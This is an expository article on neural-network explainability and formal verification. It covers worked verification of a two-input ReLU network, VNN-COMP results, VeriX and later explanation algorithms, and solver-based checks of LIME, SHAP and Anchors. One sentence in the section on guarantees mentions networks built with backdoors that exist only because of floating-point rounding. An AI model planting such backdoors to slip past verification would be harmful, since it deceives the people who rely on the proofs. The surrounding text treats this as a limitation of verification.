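# Explanations of Neural Networks and Formal Verification

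## Explanations, verifiers and what a guarantee requires

A neural network is a function whose numerical weights come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A large network has so many weights that nobody can learn what it does by reading them. Two fields of research address this problem. Explainability research, often called interpretability, produces accounts of why a network gives the outputs it gives, such as which pixels of a photograph mattered to a classification. Formal verification comes from software and hardware engineering, where a program searches for a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. For a neural network, the proof must cover a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one, while testing can try only a few of them.

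Explanations of neural networks are readable, but many come with no guarantee that they describe the network correctly. A verifier might be able to prove that an explanation is correct. Formal verification requires someone to decide what to prove, and the computation required increases steeply as networks grow. An explanation might suggest a property worth proving or make the proof easier to find.

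### Verification queries

The simplest networks to verify consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is on when its total is positive and off otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a classifier, the last layer usually gives one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. For all inputs that switch on the same units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is linear on those inputs. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, and a big network can have an enormous number of pieces.

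A verification query consists of an input condition X and an output condition Y, which together form the specification that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the specification or find a counterexample, which is an input that meets X but whose output violates Y. The most common specification is local robustness, where X contains every input that differs from one chosen input by at most ε, the perturbation radius, in each feature, and Y requires the same predicted class for all of them.

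Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, sort verifiers by two properties. A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Completeness is harder, and in practice users give it up before soundness. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) point out in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that users of complete verifiers routinely impose time limits, so even these verifiers can return "unknown".

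### A network with two inputs

The methods are easiest to see on a network small enough for pencil and paper. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5

Suppose the specification is y ≥ 0.5 on the whole unit square. The approach that needs the least computation propagates intervals through the network. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so the first unit's output does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so the second unit's output lies in [0, 1]. Combining the extremes puts y between 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. This bound is sound but inconclusive, because −0.5 is below 0.5. No input reaches the lower limit, because it combines the first unit's smallest output, which occurs only at (0, 0), with the second unit's largest output, which occurs only at (1, 0).

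Most modern verifiers track such dependencies by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs. The first unit's input is never negative on the square, so the unit equals x1 + x2 exactly. The second can be on or off, and its standard upper bound is the straight line joining the ends of its graph, here 0.5 + 0.5(x1 − x2). Substituting gives y ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2, so y is at least 0, which is a tighter bound than −0.5 but still below the true minimum of 0.5.

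Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 proves the property. Where x1 ≥ x2, the second unit is on and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2x2 + 0.5. Where x1 ≤ x2, it is off and y = x1 + x2 + 0.5. The two cases cover the square, and y is at least 0.5 in both.

Verifiers automate this with a method called branch-and-bound. In De Palma and colleagues' description, the program keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, which at first contains only the original query. It takes one, looks for a counterexample, and computes a bound. If the bound is good enough, the program closes the subproblem. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two, for example by assuming a given unit is on in one half and off in the other, and adds both halves to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. With n undecided units there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check, so efficiency depends on choosing splits that close most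 branches early.

The choice of what to split can matter a great deal. One split on the right unit proved y ≥ 0.5, but cutting the square into smaller boxes and using plain intervals on each never does. On a box that touches the bottom edge and has width w in the x1 direction, the interval bound is 0.5 − w, which approaches 0.5 as the boxes shrink but never reaches it.

Another exact method is to encode the query as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, and give it to a solver. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's encoding, a variable δ, either 0 or 1, records whether a unit is on. For the second unit's output z, the constraints are z ≥ 0, z ≥ x1 − x2, z ≤ δ and z ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − δ. Adding the violation, y < 0.5, leaves the constraints with no solution, which also proves the property.

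### How large a network a verifier can handle

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve a huge family of combinatorial problems that have no known efficient solution. Verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode the puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when the clause "a or not b or c" fails and 0 when it holds. A network that subtracts one such unit per clause from 1 outputs 1 only if every clause holds. A few more units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so that the specification can exclude them. A verifier that determines whether any remaining input gives an output of 1 therefore solves the puzzle.

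Typical verification queries can be easier than the worst case, and a yearly competition measures how well verifiers perform in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the next edition, which eleven teams entered in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It returned a proof or a counterexample within the time limit for 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track.

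| Networks | Parameters | Input features | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance (300 ReLU units) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ResNet image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
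| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 result is more limited than the network's size suggests, because the queries concern small neighbourhoods of single images, and some let only one pixel vary. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are hard to verify even at a fraction of that size. The competition's versions have two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly, and each pixel may change by only 1/255 of its range. Ladner and colleagues describe six convolutional networks that their makers had trained specifically to be verifiable. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries.

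The competition also provides evidence about soundness, since verifiers are software and can have bugs. Nobody knows the true answer to most queries in advance, so the organisers rely on counterexamples to expose false proofs. They recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, a highly ranked tool, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, though its makers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. That figure is suspect because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to catch.

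### Kinds of explanation

The two-input network becomes a classifier if we call an input positive when y ≥ 0.8. At (0.8, 0.2) the output is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the answer is positive. A popular way to explain an answer is to look at the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Here x1 > x2, so y = 2x2 + 0.5 nearby, and the gradient is 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. Setting x1 to 0 gives y = 0.2 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.7, which changes the answer to negative, so x1 matters to the answer even though its gradient is 0.

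Integrated gradients, a more careful method, does no better on this input. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies by the change in each feature. From the baseline (0, 0), the path stays where x1 > x2, so x1 gets a score of 0 and x2 gets 0.4. The scores add up to the rise in y from 0.5 to 0.9, as they should, but the path never enters the part of the square where x1 affects y.

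Both methods produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to one answer. Other attribution methods change the input and measure the effect on the output, and they can fail systematically. A sufficient explanation is a related but stricter kind of explanation. It is a set of features that provably fixes the answer while the rest vary within a stated range.

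A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree or a list of rules, built to imitate the network. For the example network, the single rule "positive when x2 ≥ 0.15" agrees with the network on 98.9% of the square. It errs only in a small triangle, which contains (0, 0.2), the point where the gradient failed. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, and a surrogate can score high on it while being wrong on the inputs for which someone needs it.

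Some explanations describe what happens inside the network. An activation pattern records which chosen units are on and which are off. In the example, the pattern "second unit on" holds in the half of the square where y depends on x2 alone. Concepts are properties with human names, such as stripes or a pedestrian, that researchers try to locate in a network's internal activity. Mechanistic interpretability studies the algorithm that the weights and activations implement. It includes the study of circuits, which are parts of the network thought to produce a particular behaviour by themselves. If the second unit of the example is deleted, the remaining circuit, ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.5, gives the same output as the full network where x1 ≤ x2 and a different output everywhere else. In large language models, single units rarely have one clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, a sparse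 autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a few active features at a time, and then try to label those features.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers combined explanation with proof before either field took its present form. In the mid-1990s, Thrun extracted if-then rules from a network and proved each one in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. His method attached an interval to every unit and used linear programming to shrink the intervals forwards and backwards through the layers. To prove "if the input lies in this box, the class is C", he added the opposite conclusion and showed that no activations could satisfy all the intervals at once, which is essentially a verification query.

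Thrun tested it on a network that modelled a robot arm mounted on a table, where some joint positions would drive the arm into the tabletop. One rule, with upper limits on two of the five joint angles, covered 17.1% of all configurations, and about eleven rules covered half. Further rules added much less, and 10,000 covered only 84.4%, because the boxes near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe configurations had to be tiny. Thrun wrote, "Neural networks are their own best description," and doubted that compact rules could ever capture an arbitrary network.

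Ten years later, the motive for extracting rules was certification. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) worked with NASA funding on a network that learned during flight in a modified F-15. They wanted rules that engineers could compare with the written requirements, and suggested checking the rules with a model checker, a verifier for conventional systems. But they derived the rules from the training data, using the smallest and largest values in each region, and did not prove that the rules matched the network. On a standard test set of iris flowers, the two agreed only 82% of the time. Verifying such rules with a model checker would therefore not have verified the network's behaviour.

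The suggestion in its modern form dates from 2016, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI. Engineers verify ordinary software with the source code at hand, but a trained network has no readable source code. A writer on the Foretellix blog with a background in verification saw the programme as an opportunity, because explanations might partly replace the missing code. They might be good enough for monitoring, some checking, debugging after a failure, and perhaps verifying a system module by module.

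The same post contains the main objection. It discusses a system that justified its bird identifications in sentences about hooked beaks and white bellies. A separate model, trained on people's descriptions of birds, wrote those sentences, so the classifier might have recognised an albatross by the sea behind it. The writer called these pseudo-explanations and thought they could still be of some use in verification. That seems right for testing, where a misleading hint only wastes some effort. But a proof that relies on a false explanation gives no guarantee, so anyone who wants one has to check the explanation too.

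### Four questions for any guarantee

Claims that combine explanations with proofs vary widely in strength, but often use the same words, such as "verified", "certified" and "provable". Four questions help distinguish them. What object is the claim about? Which inputs does it cover? Did anyone prove it, or only test it on samples? Who vouches for the specification?

The object is often something other than the system in use, such as a surrogate or a circuit. The 82% rules are an example. Even a proof about the full network usually concerns an idealised version that computes with real numbers, whereas computers round. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes an algorithm that searches for inputs on which the rounded network violates a property that a verifier had proved for the ideal one. Other researchers have built networks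 with backdoors that exist only because of rounding. The danger is greatest where a property holds with no margin, as it does in the example network at x2 = 0.15 with x1 larger. There y equals exactly 0.8, and an error in the last decimal place would turn a positive answer negative.

A claim that is false over one range of inputs can be true over a smaller one. "x1 is irrelevant at (0.8, 0.2)" is false on the unit square, but it is true and easy to prove if each input may move by at most 0.05, because the second unit then stays on and y never drops below 0.8. Most published proofs cover small neighbourhoods around known examples because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. One competition benchmark for language turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around the paraphrases of each sentence. A proof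 for the box covers those paraphrases, but most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not either.

Sampling can look very much like proof. SobolBox, one of the 2026 competitors, tests many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it sees no violation. It gave 115 such answers on ACAS Xu without a penalty, but its own developer calls them high-confidence but unsound. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is a subtler case. It extends findings about single inputs to small neighbourhoods, in language models as large as GPT-2, whose 124 million parameters make it far larger than the competition's transformers. Its bounds include a safety multiplier. With the multiplier at 2.0, random tests and deliberate attacks found no false certificate among 450 combinations of input and radius, but the headline success rate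 was 40%, compared with 54% at a multiplier of 1.5. This is decent evidence, but the multiplier is justified by the absence of observed failures, so the certificates are well-tested estimates rather than proofs.

The last question is who vouches for the specification. For ACAS Xu, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the original properties, using their knowledge of aircraft. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Local robustness specifications have less expert backing, since a dataset supplies the label and a researcher picks ε. Specifications derived from an explanation may have none. Thrun's rules were provably true of his network, but no rule extracted from the network could show whether the arm would clear the table, because that depended on how well the network had learned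 the arm's geometry.

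## VeriX and proofs that certain input features fix a prediction

Each of Thrun's rules covered a region of inputs, and he needed thousands of rules to describe most of the robot arm's positions. Later researchers took on the easier problem of explaining one prediction at a time. For a single photograph, a program can search for a set of pixels that fixes the network's prediction whatever values the other pixels take, and a verifier can prove that the set does so.

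### Sufficient explanations

A set A of input features is a sufficient explanation of the prediction at input x if every input that agrees with x on A gets the same prediction. Logicians call A an abductive explanation, usually only if it is minimal, meaning that removing any feature from A would break this guarantee. The set of all features is always sufficient, so only smaller sets are informative. A minimal set may not be the smallest sufficient set, and finding the smallest can require searching exponentially many minimal sets.

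In the original definition, which *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still uses, each feature in B ranges over every value it can take. This test is harsh for images and takes a lot of computation. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) put the limit for such explanations at networks with a few tens of ReLU units.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, introduced a program, VeriX, that limits how far the features in B can move. A is then a sufficient explanation if, for every input x′ that agrees with x on A,

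‖x′_B − x_B‖ ≤ ε implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here ε is the perturbation radius. In the experiments below, each feature in B can change by up to ε independently of the others. The tolerance δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. For a classifier, δ is 0, so the predicted class must stay the same. For a regression network, the user chooses δ. Once A is given, checking the condition is an ordinary local robustness query with the features in A held fixed, so any verifier can do it.

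### Freeing one feature at a time

To find A, VeriX uses a deletion algorithm, which starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. At each step, it uses the verifier to check whether the prediction can change when that feature and those already removed vary by up to ε and the rest keep their original values. If the verifier proves that it cannot, VeriX removes the feature. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature stays in the explanation and keeps its original value. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 queries. One pass is enough because later steps only let more features vary, so the counterexample that kept a feature in the explanation would still be valid if that feature were freed at the end.

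The two-input network from the previous section classifies (0.8, 0.2) as positive, with an output of 0.9 against a threshold of 0.8. Suppose ε = 0.5 and inputs must stay in the unit square. VeriX first frees x1, which can then lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1 while x2 stays at 0.2. On that range x1 exceeds x2, so y = 2x2 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the verifier proves that the classification stays positive. Freeing x2 as well admits the counterexample (0.8, 0), where y = 0.5, so the explanation is {x2}.

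With ε = 1, x1 can fall to 0 in the first query, where y = 0.7, so VeriX adds x1 to the explanation. The second query holds x1 at 0.8 and frees x2, and (0.8, 0) is again a counterexample, so the explanation becomes {x1, x2}. x1 enters the explanation at ε = 0.7, the distance it must fall before the output reaches the threshold. At ε = 0.05 or less, no allowed change to the inputs can change the answer, and the explanation is empty. The gradient and integrated gradients both gave x1 a score of 0 at this input, which is right for changes of up to 0.7 and wrong for larger ones.

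The order in which VeriX frees the features can also change the explanation. At (0.1, 0.4) the output is 1.0, which leaves a margin of 0.2. With ε = 0.15 the second unit stays off, so y = x1 + x2 + 0.5. Lowering x1 to 0, its minimum, reduces the output by 0.1, and lowering x2 to 0.25 reduces it by 0.15. Either reduction is within the margin, but together they total 0.25, which exceeds it. If VeriX frees x1 first, the explanation is {x2}, and if it frees x2 first, the explanation is {x1}. Both are correct and minimal, so whether a feature is irrelevant depends on which other features stay fixed.

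Wu and colleagues prove that VeriX produces a sufficient explanation if the verifier is sound, and a minimal one if the verifier is also complete. When the verifier returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the feature in the explanation, so a weak verifier, if sound, can produce explanations that are sufficient but larger than necessary.

### Counterexamples and the duality with explanations

A complete verifier produces a counterexample for every feature that VeriX keeps. Explainability researchers call these inputs counterfactuals, and obtaining them takes no computation beyond the verification itself. For a handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues coloured each kept pixel by the class of its counterexample, and could see which pixels stopped the answer from changing to 8, 5 or 2.

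A counterexample for a kept feature may also change features that VeriX has already freed, so it does not show that the kept feature alone changes the prediction. At (0.1, 0.4), VeriX has already freed x1 when it tests x2, and the counterexample (0, 0.25) changes both. Wu and colleagues propose looking for bias in a diagnosis network by checking whether skin tone appears in the explanation. If it does, the counterexample may also have changed other attributes of the patient. Testing skin tone first avoids this problem, because the first query allows only that feature to change.

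Huang and Marques-Silva worked out the general relation between explanations and adversarial examples, which are inputs close to x that get a different prediction. A set of features is contrastive if changing only those features, by at most ε, can change the prediction. The features in which an adversarial example differs from x therefore form a contrastive set. A sufficient explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive set, since otherwise changing only features outside the explanation could change the prediction. They prove that the minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal sets that include a feature from every contrastive set. They also prove that the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that include a feature from every sufficient explanation.

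In the small network, at (0.8, 0.2) with ε = 1, both {x1} and {x2} are contrastive, so an explanation needs both features. At (0.1, 0.4) with ε = 0.15, the only contrastive set is {x1, x2}, so either feature alone is enough. The duality lets a program list all the explanations of a prediction rather than just one. It also lets any sufficiently reliable tool for finding adversarial examples compute an explanation with at most one call per feature, so explanations take less computation as those tools improve.

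### Digits, traffic signs and a taxiing aircraft

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX with Marabou, a complete verifier, on very small networks. The digit classifier and the traffic-sign classifier, which distinguished ten kinds of sign, each had 20 ReLU units. The digit classifier was 92% accurate, although much better ones were easy to train at the time.

With ε at 5% of the pixel range, the average explanation of a digit contained 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. For traffic signs, with ε at only 0.5%, the average was 357 of 1,024 pixels and 854 seconds. VeriX frees the least sensitive pixels first. It measures sensitivity by how much the network's confidence changes when a pixel is set to zero or inverted. When the pixels were processed in random order instead, the average explanation of a digit grew to 294 pixels.

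The explanations of signs mostly stayed inside the sign, on the arrow of "keep right" or the number on a speed limit. Those of digits included many black background pixels. To recognize a "2", the network relied on the white strokes and also on the absence of white at the left and in the middle, because white there would have suggested a 0 or a 3. An explanation with only the strokes would therefore have been wrong, even though it would have matched how a person sees a "2".

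Anchors, an older method, uses random sampling to look for parts of an image that nearly always fix the answer. It took less than half a minute per image, but its explanations of digits were much larger than VeriX's, averaging 495 pixels. Only 37 of 100 passed a test in which Wu and colleagues overlaid the rest of the image with 1,000 other images. They give VeriX a score of 100%, but the comparison is uneven because VeriX's proof covers changes of at most 5% per pixel, while overlaying another image can turn a pixel from black to white. The experiment doesn't show how VeriX's explanations would have done in the overlay test.

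The third network, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway using a camera on the right wing, and a controller steers according to the estimate. The network takes a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels, has 30 ReLU units, and has an average error of 0.82 metres. The explanations followed the centreline and the more distant edge line. They also included an empty area at the bottom middle of the image, where the centreline would appear if the aircraft were in a different position. In a separate timing test at ε = 3%, an explanation took about two minutes for a simple network on this task and almost two and a half hours for a small convolutional one.

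The proofs hold only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values. A change in the weather alters every pixel, so the proofs do not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that modest changes, such as the brightness changes that come with different weather, will not compromise taxiing. The tolerance δ also limits only how far the network's estimate can move from its original value, which may already be wrong by most of a metre.

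### Larger networks

The time needed to compute an explanation is roughly the number of queries multiplied by the time each one takes, and researchers have tried to reduce both. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a program that tests whole batches of features and splits a batch in half when the proof fails. It chooses the order in which it tests features by bounding how far the output can fall when each feature moves by ε. For a convolutional sign classifier, the average time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the explanation shrank from 569 to 356 pixels.

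Freeing several features at once can change the prediction even when freeing any one of them alone cannot, as with x1 and x2 at (0.1, 0.4). *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to calculate the margin by which the predicted class beats each rival, and the most that freeing each feature could reduce that margin. The program frees the features with the smallest possible reductions first, and stops when freeing the next one would bring the total above the margin. It then recomputes the bounds and repeats. In the small example, the margin is 0.2 and freeing x1 and x2 could reduce it by 0.1 and 0.15 respectively, so the program would free x1 and stop.

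FAME doesn't need the order of features fixed in advance, and it uses fast, incomplete bounds. For a convolutional sign classifier, it found explanations of 322 pixels in 7 seconds, while VeriX+ found explanations of 338 pixels in 185 seconds. FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s for one of the four networks, at 333 pixels against 313, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. They also explained predictions of a ResNet, a deeper kind of image classifier, from the verification competition.

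Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, instead shrink the network by merging units that behave alike on the inputs in question. The merged network outputs a range for each class that contains the original network's output. If the predicted class's range is above all the others, the features held fixed are sufficient for the merged network and therefore for the original. If the ranges overlap, the program finds an input where they do and runs the original network on it. If the original network's prediction changes, the feature being tested belongs in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging caused the overlap, so the program splits some merged units and tries again.

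This technique, abstraction and refinement, reaches the same minimal explanation as the deletion algorithm if both run to the end. It took 122 seconds instead of 208 for digits, and 2.8 hours instead of 6.5 for traffic signs. The difference is larger under a time limit. After 100 seconds per digit, Bassan and colleagues' explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. All of these explanations are valid because the deletion algorithm can stop at any time and return the features it has not yet freed.

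De Palma and colleagues have handled the largest networks so far, using an algorithm called FaVeX that reuses work from one query to the next. Consecutive queries differ by one or a few features, so FaVeX can start from the branch-and-bound cases that settled the previous query. It also looks for counterexamples by taking the input that has come closest to being one and changing only the new feature. On a digit network with 20 ReLU units, FaVeX took 21 seconds on average, compared with 183 seconds when testing features one by one.

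Speed alone was not enough for their convolutional networks, which had about 230,000 ReLU units. With 60 seconds per query, the standard procedure found no counterexamples, so every feature in its explanations was there because the verifier had run out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition to separate the features that the verifier proves irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and those it cannot settle. Unsettled features may vary in all later queries, which enlarges the search region and makes counterexamples easier to find.

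| Images and radius | Procedure | Features kept | With a counterexample | Unsettled | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.25 | Standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| Digits, ε = 0.25 | FaVeX, three groups | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | FaVeX, three groups | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 minutes |

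These are rounded averages over only three images per dataset, for networks trained to be easy to verify. For the digits, the proof covers changes to about 327 of the 784 pixels while the other 457 stay fixed.

A counterexample is also weaker evidence here than in VeriX that a feature is needed, because it may depend on changes to unsettled features. In De Palma and colleagues' nine-feature example, the standard procedure proves that x8 is irrelevant, but the new procedure keeps x8 because of a counterexample that must also change the unsettled feature x7. The three groups accurately record the verifier's results, but the explanation may contain features that the same verifier could prove unnecessary.

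### Proofs about wrong predictions

VeriX explains the network's prediction whether or not it is correct. If the network misclassifies a 7 as a 1, VeriX will find pixels that, when held fixed, provably keep the prediction at 1. The proof is about the full network and covers a small box around one input, but its specification comes from the network's own output, which no one has checked for correctness. When an image is not robust to changes in all its pixels, a plain robustness check returns only a counterexample, while VeriX returns a large set of pixels that can vary together within the box without changing the prediction.

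The size of an explanation gives some indication of whether the prediction is wrong. In the VeriX+ experiments, explanations averaged 177 pixels for digits that the network classified correctly and 399 for those it got wrong. This makes sense, since a wrong answer often has a thin margin, so fewer pixels can vary without changing the prediction. A simple classifier trained to detect errors from explanation size and the network's confidence was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, on samples where half the predictions were wrong. Explanation size also separated digits from unrelated photographs better than confidence did. These findings are statistical, though, and the proofs behind each explanation do not make them more certain. A user would also have to wait for the explanation before getting the warning.

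Letting a person decide which errors matter can also make the proof more useful. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that VeriX treats all errors alike. Mistaking a stop sign for "no passing" is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 60 km/h limit, but if "no passing" is the nearest alternative, it will largely determine which pixels VeriX keeps. Their program, ViTaX, takes a dangerous class from the user and ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards it. It then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all vary by ε without that class scoring higher than the correct one.

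ViTaX varies the pixels in the explanation, whereas VeriX holds them fixed and varies the rest. Its guarantee is also narrower than VeriX's, which rules out every other class, including the dangerous one. Wang and colleagues summarize their guarantee as saying that the original classification persists, but their basic condition compares only two classes, so the network could still predict a third. The advantage of ViTaX is that its specification has a reason behind it, because someone who knows about traffic has chosen which confusion to rule out.

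### Inputs that would never occur

A verifier lets every freed pixel change independently, and most of the resulting images look like faint static that no camera would produce. If the prediction changes only on such images, the explanation may reflect an irrelevant weakness. This objection is strongest against the original definition, which lets freed pixels take any value. Wu and colleagues criticize earlier work for this reason, and they respond by bounding the perturbations.

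If a set of features fixes the prediction on a large set of inputs, it also fixes it on the realistic inputs among them. The explanation therefore remains sufficient when only realistic inputs are considered, but it may no longer be minimal. In the small network with ε = 1, x1 is in the explanation because of inputs such as (0, 0.2). If x1 were always at least 0.1 in practice, {x2} would be enough. Unrealistic inputs can also make the explanation's counterexamples misleading.

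A smaller ε keeps the inputs closer to the original image, and Wu and colleagues suggest choosing it so that counterexamples stay within the data the network will receive. But at ε = 1%, every pixel in one image of a "0" became irrelevant, which left nothing to explain. Small, independent pixel changes also differ from realistic ones such as a shadow, which changes thousands of pixels together by a large amount. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method for text that restricts the inputs more meaningfully, by letting each word change only to one of its nearest neighbours in meaning. To do something similar for images, someone would have to describe the realistic changes in a form a verifier can use. The proof would then not cover any kind of real image that the description left out.

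### From one input to all inputs

Each explanation holds near one input. With continuous features, no finite number of explanations can directly cover the whole input space, because each one requires some features to have exact values. At (0.8, 0.2) with ε = 0.5, the explanation {x2} covers the inputs where x2 is exactly 0.2 and x1 is between 0.3 and 1. These inputs form a line segment, and no finite number of line segments can fill the square of possible inputs.

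Discrete features make it easier to cover every possible input with explanations. If a network has ten yes-or-no features, an explanation under the original definition that fixes three of them is a rule covering an eighth of all possible inputs. A program could collect such rules until they covered every case, although some networks might need a great many.

For continuous features, the explanation has to use ranges instead of exact values, as Thrun's rules do. In the small network, the rule "both inputs are at least 0.15" guarantees a positive answer, and so does "x2 is at least 0.3". Together they cover 98.7% of the positive inputs. Each rule describes a box, and no finite number of boxes can completely fill the triangle left uncovered along a slanted part of the boundary. This gap hardly matters with two inputs, but Thrun's boxes left a much larger gap with only five joint angles, and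 a small digit image has 784 pixels.

Explaining a large sample of inputs proves nothing about other inputs. Every prediction has a sufficient explanation, because the whole input always counts as one, so we learn nothing about the network merely by finding an explanation for each of a thousand test images. We would learn more if the explanation lay entirely within the traffic sign in 990 of them. Those thousand separate calculations would give a statistical estimate of how often the background matters. Each new image would still need its own proof, which takes more than an hour for the largest networks so far.

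## Checking LIME, SHAP and Anchors against exact reasoning

LIME, SHAP and Anchors, the most widely used tools for explaining predictions, only need to run a model on altered copies of an input, so they work on networks far too large to verify. Their explanations come without proofs, but on small models researchers can check them with the same kind of exact reasoning that VeriX uses.

### What the three methods compute

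LIME (2016) randomly alters an input's features, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys variants that sample differently or fit a tree instead of a linear model, so the explanation depends on these choices as well as on the network. The weights become a testable claim about the network only when someone interprets them, for example as showing that the features with the largest weights are enough to determine the prediction.

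LIME's creators introduced Anchors, the sampling method that Wu and colleagues compared with VeriX, two years after LIME. Anchors returns an if-then rule. Altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule should get the same prediction as the original with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. This is a claim about the network's behaviour, but Anchors only estimates the probability.

SHAP scores features with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are features, and the payoff of a set of features S is the value function v(S), the model's average output when the features in S keep their original values and the others vary. If we fix the features one at a time in random order, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when we fix that feature.

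For the input (0.8, 0.2) to the two-input network from the first section, with unfixed features set to 0, v is 0.5 with nothing fixed, 0.5 with x1 fixed, 0.7 with x2 fixed and 0.9 with both fixed. Fixing x1 adds 0 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.3 for x2. The number of sets of fixed features doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP usually estimates Shapley values. A SHAP score is good evidence about the network's behaviour only if the estimate is close to the exact value and the exact value measures what the user thinks it does.

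### Tests with a solver

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tested LIME and Anchors on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are much easier to reason about than neural networks. Each model had 50 trees of depth three per class. LIME ranks features instead of choosing a set, so the researchers had it return as many features as a minimal sufficient explanation of the same prediction contained.

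A solver then searched the whole feature space for an input that matched the explanation but got a different prediction. If it found one, the explanation was incorrect. Otherwise the program tried to remove features. The explanation was redundant if a smaller set was still sufficient, and correct if every feature was necessary.

One example is a toy model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad also satisfies this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model doesn't use hair or teeth. A provably sufficient explanation is that the animal has a backbone and a tail, and no legs, feathers, milk or fins.

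*Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) added results for SHAP. The table gives the percentages of incorrect, redundant and correct explanations, in that order.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 5,579 | 61.3 / 7.9 / 30.8 | 80.5 / 1.6 / 17.9 | 70.7 / 10.2 / 19.1 |
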